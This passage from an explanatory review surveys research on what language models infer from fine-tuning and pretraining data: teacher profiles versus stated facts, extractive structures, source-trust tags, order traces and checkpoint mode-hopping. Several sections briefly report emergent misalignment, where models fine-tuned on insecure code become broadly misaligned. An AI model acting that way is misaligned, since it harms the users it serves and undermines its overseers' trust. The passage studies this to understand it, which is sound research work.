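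They also asked a model to write out what followed from the documents while it had them in its prompt, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did much better, and in many cases better than putting the documents in the prompt. The model could work out the conclusions from the original documents, but ordinary fine-tuning had not led it to do so.

### When statements and examples disagree

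Sometimes a corpus states the general fact, but its examples suggest something else. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned models on 300 short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version, about 80% of the European teachers were men and about 80% of the African teachers were women. Models trained only on the profiles inferred this unstated regional pattern and gave roughly the same proportions for new countries on the same continents.

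Meinke and Evans then added statements that contradicted the pattern for some of the missing countries, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. Every model's predictions shifted towards the statements, but most shifted only a little. Measured in log odds, a full shift from the regional pattern to the statements would be about 3.6, which takes the probability of a woman from 20% to 90%. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, shifted by 0.52, which would take 20% to about 30%. The smallest, with 0.4 billion, shifted by 0.31. Llama-2 7B shifted the most, by 1.46, which would take 20% to about 52%.

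In another experiment, Llama-2 7B was trained on examples of refusing medical questions and on statements that it should answer questions about certain parts of the body. The statements raised the log-odds of answering by 0.58. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from 1% to 3%, though by the usual formula 1% would become about 1.8%. Either way, the model would still almost always refuse.

The shifts are small, but words occurring together don't fully explain them. The largest GPT-3 still shifted by 0.35 when the statements used "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", the words the model had to produce. It also shifted by 0.31 when the question named a country's capital instead of the country. So the models had connected the statements with the profiles but gave the statements little weight.

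It is debatable how much weight the statements about Italian teachers deserved. A language model learns to predict text, and text can include false statements. But the profiles contained no Italians, so the statements were the only direct evidence about Italy. An ideal learner that trusted them at all should have changed its beliefs about Italian teachers substantially.

### Wrong inference or misleading data?

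A model can reason well and still reach a false conclusion if its data are misleading, as in the corpus that left out everyone who changed colour. To tell whether bad reasoning or misleading data caused the error, a researcher has to compare the model's conclusion with what the data justify, as well as with the truth.

In an invented corpus, researchers can calculate this comparison, as with the Parisians who code in Java. The link was a sound conclusion with four people per city but not with one, so a model that is equally confident in both cases isn't adjusting for the amount of evidence. The reversal curse needs no calculation, because "Daphne Barrington directed the film" entails that the film's director was Daphne Barrington, regardless of prior beliefs. For insecure code, whether the inference is sound depends on the prior. A learner with good reason to think that bad traits go together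 could reasonably suspect the assistant of malice, so the stories about villains in its training data might have misled it.

A second check is to give the model the same documents in its prompt and ask what it concludes from them. If it draws the same false conclusion, the documents or its earlier beliefs are probably responsible. If it draws that conclusion only after fine-tuning, the training process is a more likely cause. The check is weak when the evidence is spread over thousands of documents, as with the hidden cities, because a model given those documents in its prompt may fail to draw even a correct conclusion.

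Researchers can also change the evidence and check whether the conclusion changes by the right amount. If half of the Parisians in a new version of the corpus code in Python, confidence that Paul codes in Java should drop to about half. Emergent misalignment doesn't change the way a conclusion drawn from all the evidence would. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on insecure code, then removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. A learner that gave equal weight to all 6,000 bad answers and 200 good ones would still predict that about 97% of answers are bad.

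## Does the order of the training data change what is inferred?

The 200 harmless examples that removed the misalignment caused by insecure code came after the 6,000 bad ones. So few may have been enough because they came last. Testing this would require training another copy of the model on the same 6,200 examples in a different order and comparing the two. If the copies draw different conclusions, the training is order-dependent. An ideal learner would draw the same conclusion from either order.

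A model's conclusions may also depend on when in training it is tested, which is separate from the effect of data order. Checking this requires several checkpoints from a single run, but no reordering of the data. Either effect could occur without the other; for example, a model's conclusions could waver during training but end up the same for every order.

### Storing a fact where the model can use it

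*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the most detailed account of why order should matter. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. The model could answer "Japanese", a word that the training sentence doesn't contain.

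Feng and colleagues explain this with what they call an extractive structure, which consists of three groups of components. A component is either an attention head or an MLP (a block that transforms each token's activations separately). Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights, so that "John Doe" now leads to "Tokyo". Upstream components process the question and pass on a representation of John Doe, which retrieves the stored fact. Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". The upstream and downstream components could already perform these steps before fine-tuning.

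To identify each component's role, the researchers considered swapping parts between the original model and the fine-tuned one. A component is informative if giving the original model that component's fine-tuned weights makes the right answer more probable. It is downstream if, with its original weights, it makes the right answer more probable when given the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. It is upstream if removing its output does more harm when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. In practice, the researchers estimated these effects from gradients instead of making every swap.

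The estimates placed the fact about John Doe mostly in the early and middle layers. Feng and colleagues then tried another kind of fact, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and asked the model who is mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. For these facts, the useful changes were in the late layers. They checked this difference by training only some of the layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, again counted from 0. For the original model, this rank was between 9 and 10.

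| Layers trained | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 only | 6.50 | 0.50 |

The model had learned the training facts perfectly in all six cases, so a recall test would not have distinguished them. If only the last eight layers store where John Doe lives, the model retrieves "Tokyo" too late for other layers to turn it into a language. To name the mayor, the model must first work out the city from the temple, so it needs the new fact later. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports that models retrieve fine-tuned facts by two routes, one while reading a name and another just before answering.

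### Facts before their implications

The downstream components have to suit how training stores facts, and Feng and colleagues propose that they develop this match during pretraining. Suppose a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence stating that this person speaks Japanese. Gradient descent can improve the model's prediction by storing the new sentence, or by strengthening components that retrieve "Tokyo" and convert it to "Japanese". Those components also help predict which languages other people speak. If the sentence about language comes first, the model has no city to retrieve and can only store the sentence. When it later learns where the person lives, it already predicts the language correctly, so there is little error left for gradient descent to reduce by strengthening those components.

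Feng and colleagues tested this with a rule that the model couldn't have known beforehand. They paired 20 cities with 20 animals at random and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug". Anyone who daxes Tokyo, for example, also wugs the tiger. No sentence states the pairing, so the model had to infer it from sentences about 80 invented people, with one sentence giving each person's city and another giving the animal. They then fine-tuned the model on the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could supply their animals. This is an extension test, since the training data never mentions those people's animals.

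One copy of the model was trained on all the cities before any of the animals, another on all the animals first, and a third on the sentences shuffled together. All three learned the 160 training sentences, but the model trained on the animals first did significantly worse than the other two on the new people. Order also affected the results for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

This is order dependence in the strict sense, because the sentences were the same in each case. It also concerns the inference of an unstated rule, not just recall. The shuffled model, which saw both kinds of sentence throughout, did well too, which suggests that the cities-first model's success was not due only to having seen the animals most recently.

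The theory doesn't explain why the animals-first model improved slightly on the new people, because that model should have had no way of getting from a city to an animal. In an earlier draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, the researchers wrote that the model could make the inference only in the other two orders. The later paper allows for a second, unknown mechanism. In their experiments on real cities and languages, the inference often appeared only at certain learning rates.

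A further test would be whether the model trained on animals first can infer a new person's city from their animal. Each animal goes with one city, so the animals could equally well count as the facts and the cities as their implications, and by the same reasoning the model should be able to make this inference. If it can, then order determines the direction in which a model can reason. Otherwise, training on animals first may just be worse for learning.

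### Moving the skill to another model

Another experiment tested whether the model trained on cities first had really learned a method. Feng and colleagues saved its weights after the cities, W(cities), and again after the animals, W(cities, animals). If the theory is right, the difference between them contains the method for getting from a city to an animal. They trained another copy on the same people with the cities reassigned at random, and added the difference to its weights:

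W(graft) = W(reassigned cities) + W(cities, animals) − W(cities).

A model that had only stored the animals would give the original answers, while a model with the method would give the animals that go with the reassigned cities. The control used the same procedure, but with the weight change from a model that learned the animals without having learned the cities. The table shows the average ranks for OLMo-7B.

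| Model | Animals for the reassigned cities | Original animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reassigned cities, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The graft mostly transferred the method, but it also transferred some of the original answers, so the model had both learned the method and memorised some of the sentences. The control graft, which came from learning the animals before any cities, transferred almost nothing but stored answers. This shows fairly directly that a model that has not yet learned any cities stores sentences.

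Putting facts first doesn't guarantee that a model can use them, though. Allen-Zhu and Li also taught the facts before the questions, but their models trained on one biography per person couldn't use those facts, even with about 7,000 parameters per person and 1,350 exposures to each person.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes between active facts, which support further inferences, and inert facts, which a model can only recall. Whether a fact was active depended on the task. The best predictor of later generalisation, better than recall, was how easily a linear probe could read the fact from the model before fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but it held after controlling for recall and for how often the subjects appeared. What a model infers from new documents therefore seems to depend on how earlier training encoded its knowledge.

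### Learning which source to trust

Earlier training can also affect how much a model learns from later documents. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on facts about famous people whose names were replaced with random aliases. Some documents were questions with answers, which might show that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as xyz to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, used as tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other tag never did.

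In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, all of which were correct, whichever tag they had. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. The model's training loss was practically the same for both tags, so the difference didn't come from learning some definitions better than others as text.

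The model inferred from many examples that definitions with a certain tag are true, although this is not stated anywhere in the data. It then applied this to new definitions, so this is another high-level fact that passes the test of extension. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from each source without a training procedure designed for that purpose. It also occurred, weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on definitions of numbers, and in an image classifier.

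Part of the explanation may be in the gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss on a definition and q the gradient of the loss on a related question, then a small step on the definition changes the question's loss by about

−η g · q,

where η is the learning rate. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the definition helps with the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this after the first stage had begun, for definitions that the model hadn't yet trained on. The alignment was greater for those with the reliable tag, so the model was already prepared to learn more from them. It probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. A probe couldn't recover the tag from its internal state at that point, at least with definitions in the usual word order.

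Definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen led to better answers about names than definitions with the reliable tag did, a result that remains unexplained. The researchers didn't find this when they trained on both stages at once. The main effect, however, was just as strong as in two-stage training. The two-stage experiment shows that earlier documents can change what a model learns from later ones, but the evidence about a source needn't come first. Neither schedule put the new definitions before that evidence, so these experiments don't show what would happen in the reverse order.

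### Traces of order and overwritten facts

Models also retain information about the order in which they learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on data about 16,000 people, identified by aliases and divided into six groups, training on one group at a time. They then gave the model questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay roughly along a straight line in training order when projected onto a suitable plane. A probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe hadn't been trained on. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start of training, the probe did no better than chance.

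Retraining on an earlier group moved that group to the recent end of the line, so a group's position mainly reflects how recently the model was trained on it. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because 30 further passes through all the groups mixed together made them equally recent, and the probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence explained little of the effect.

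The weights can carry a trace of the order of the training data, even after long training on shuffled data, but that doesn't mean the trace affects what the model infers. After further fine-tuning, a model could identify which of two stages an alias came from with about 80% accuracy, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use this information in ordinary answers. They also didn't test what happens when an early document contradicts a late one. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's Cambridge thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), presents the tags and the record of order as two abilities that standard training produces even though it isn't designed to produce them.

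Order affects particular facts more plainly, because new ones can overwrite old ones. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters on a large table of facts about companies, such as each one's founding date and legal representative. When a model learned two kinds of fact one after the other, the second kind displaced much of the first. They suggest this is one reason large models are poor at rare facts, since so much other training comes between mentions. Their result is about storage in fairly small models. It doesn't show that later documents would displace a general rule, which might survive because many different documents keep reinforcing it.

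### One model, tested at different times

Even if the order of the documents is fixed, a model's answers can depend on which checkpoint is tested. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed four open models through pretraining: OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. In one of their tests, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the series. A model that continues the series instead of doing the arithmetic gets the last sum wrong. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such jumps mode-hopping.

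In another test, the prompt lists 90 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The test has only five questions for each historical figure, so a change on one or two of them changes the score a lot.

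Both tests put the evidence in the prompt. To test inference from training documents, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on hidden cities and unnamed functions, as in the experiments of Treutlein and colleagues. Only some checkpoints learned to name the city or define the function. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less. If fine-tuning works by connecting a name to a concept the model already has, it should fail whenever the model can't use that concept. Wen and colleagues conjecture something similar.

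The researchers considered several ordinary explanations for the jumps. The models' scores on ten common datasets stayed steady, so they were not unstable at everything. The jumps remained when the researchers measured probabilities directly, so they weren't just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn a slight change in probability into a large jump. Too little training can't be the cause, because the models had received 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for their size. The mixture of data hadn't changed between checkpoints either, since all of them came from the general part of pretraining, where the documents were in random order.

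Another possibility was that gradient descent keeps overshooting, so that a checkpoint's behaviour depends on where the last step landed. The researchers took a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B and trained it for one more step on random documents. The answers hardly changed, even at a high learning rate. This rules out answers that flip with every step, but the neighbouring checkpoints above are 20 billion tokens apart, and small changes can add up between them. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them.

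Wen and colleagues think instead that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for a model's limited capacity. On this view, the data in each stretch of pretraining can change which of them prevails. Larger models generalised more often, as one would expect if capacity were the constraint, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared models that had used the same amount of computation. The hypothesis also has to explain why successive stretches of a shuffled corpus would have such different effects. Twenty billion tokens drawn at random should contain nearly the same mixture as the next 20 billion, so something in the model would have to magnify small differences.

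A preliminary experiment suggests that the differences matter. Wen and colleagues looked for parts of the original training data that had moved OLMo3-32B towards arithmetic on the test with the series of sums, and parts that had moved it towards continuing the series. They then trained an intermediate checkpoint further on one of these selections or on random data. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on random data, but either selection kept it to the expected behaviour. This is good evidence that the choice of data can control the result, though only for one test and one model, and the researchers used the same test to select the data and to judge the result.

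The swings differed from task to task, so a checkpoint that did well on one often did badly on another. Even on two sets of film reviews, the scores had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint still mattered in practice. After the same further training in mathematics, a checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on difficult science questions, while one taken at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

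These results are only indirect evidence that order matters. Wen and colleagues did not train a model on the same documents shuffled into a different order, and their selection experiment changed which documents the model saw as well as when it saw them. But if the most recent data determines which method the model ends up using, then swapping that data with earlier data should change the finished model.

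### People who change colour, first, last or mixed in

Suppose the Red and Blue corpus describes 100 people in four documents each. Ninety people keep one colour, and the other ten are Red in two documents and Blue in two. The earlier ideal learner with two values of α ends with odds of about 10⁴⁹ to 1 that colours nearly always last, wherever those ten people appear in the training order.

A forgetful learner would be different. Suppose that before each new person it shrinks the logarithm of its odds, L, to 80% of its previous value:

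L(new) = 0.8 L(old) + ln r,

where r is the ideal learner's ratio for that person, 4.68 if constant and 1/13.6 if changeable. The table shows where it ends up, along with the probability it gives that Tomas Lind, seen once as Red, will be Red next time.

| Position of the ten changeable people | Odds that colours nearly always last | Lind is Red next time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,200 to 1 in favour | 0.95 |
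| Last | 50,000 to 1 against | 0.55 |
| Every tenth person, tested just before one | 1,200 to 1 in favour | 0.95 |
| Every tenth person, tested just after one | 21 to 1 in favour | 0.94 |

This learner effectively remembers about five people, far too few for a realistic network, and nobody has measured how quickly a network would forget such a rule. But the same forgetting produces both effects: the first two rows differ because of the order of the documents, and the last two only because of when the test happens. When the exceptions are spread out, the odds vary a good deal, but the prediction about Lind hardly changes.

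The prediction for changeable people who come last has the most support. A network tested soon afterwards should assign a lower probability to Lind staying Red than a network trained on the shuffled corpus. Lu and colleagues found that later facts displace earlier ones, and the 200 harmless examples reversed a broad conclusion drawn from 6,000 earlier examples. Neither experiment tested whether reordering the same documents changes a general rule that the network infers, so predicting that the network would lose the rule about colours is still an extrapolation. It might lose the colours of the early people and keep the rule.

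We can only guess what would happen if the changeable people came first. Training on the 90 constant people afterwards could overwrite what the network had learned from them, leaving it too confident that colours last. Early training might instead have a lasting effect, as in the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, where attention patterns from early in the run slowed the learning of facts about individuals. The trace of order that survived 30 passes of mixed training doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it may not affect the network's answers.

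Feng and colleagues' model trained on a shuffled corpus did well with the cities and animals, which is evidence that mixing need not prevent a model from inferring a rule. We can only guess whether successive checkpoints would disagree about Lind. Wen and colleagues found their jumps in models with billions of parameters, on tasks where a shortcut competed with the right method.

The theory of extractive structures doesn't predict where in the training order the changeable people should go. Every person has several documents that give a colour, so whichever comes first can serve as the fact and the others as its implications. The theory does apply to links between colour and something else. Suppose that every Red votes on Tuesdays and every Blue on Thursdays, but no document states this general rule. If all the documents about voting came before any that mention colours, a model should be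 poor at inferring a new Red's voting day. There is direct evidence for this prediction from four models, because the experiment with cities and animals had the same structure.

The experiments with tags support a weaker prediction. Suppose that a gazette always reports people's colours correctly, a tabloid never does, and other documents show which is right. A model that has learned this should learn more from a single report in the gazette that Lind is Blue than from the same report in the tabloid. If only the tabloid reported changes of colour, the model might discount those reports and continue to treat colours as permanent, but nobody has tested whether discounting a source also keeps a model from abandoning a general rule.
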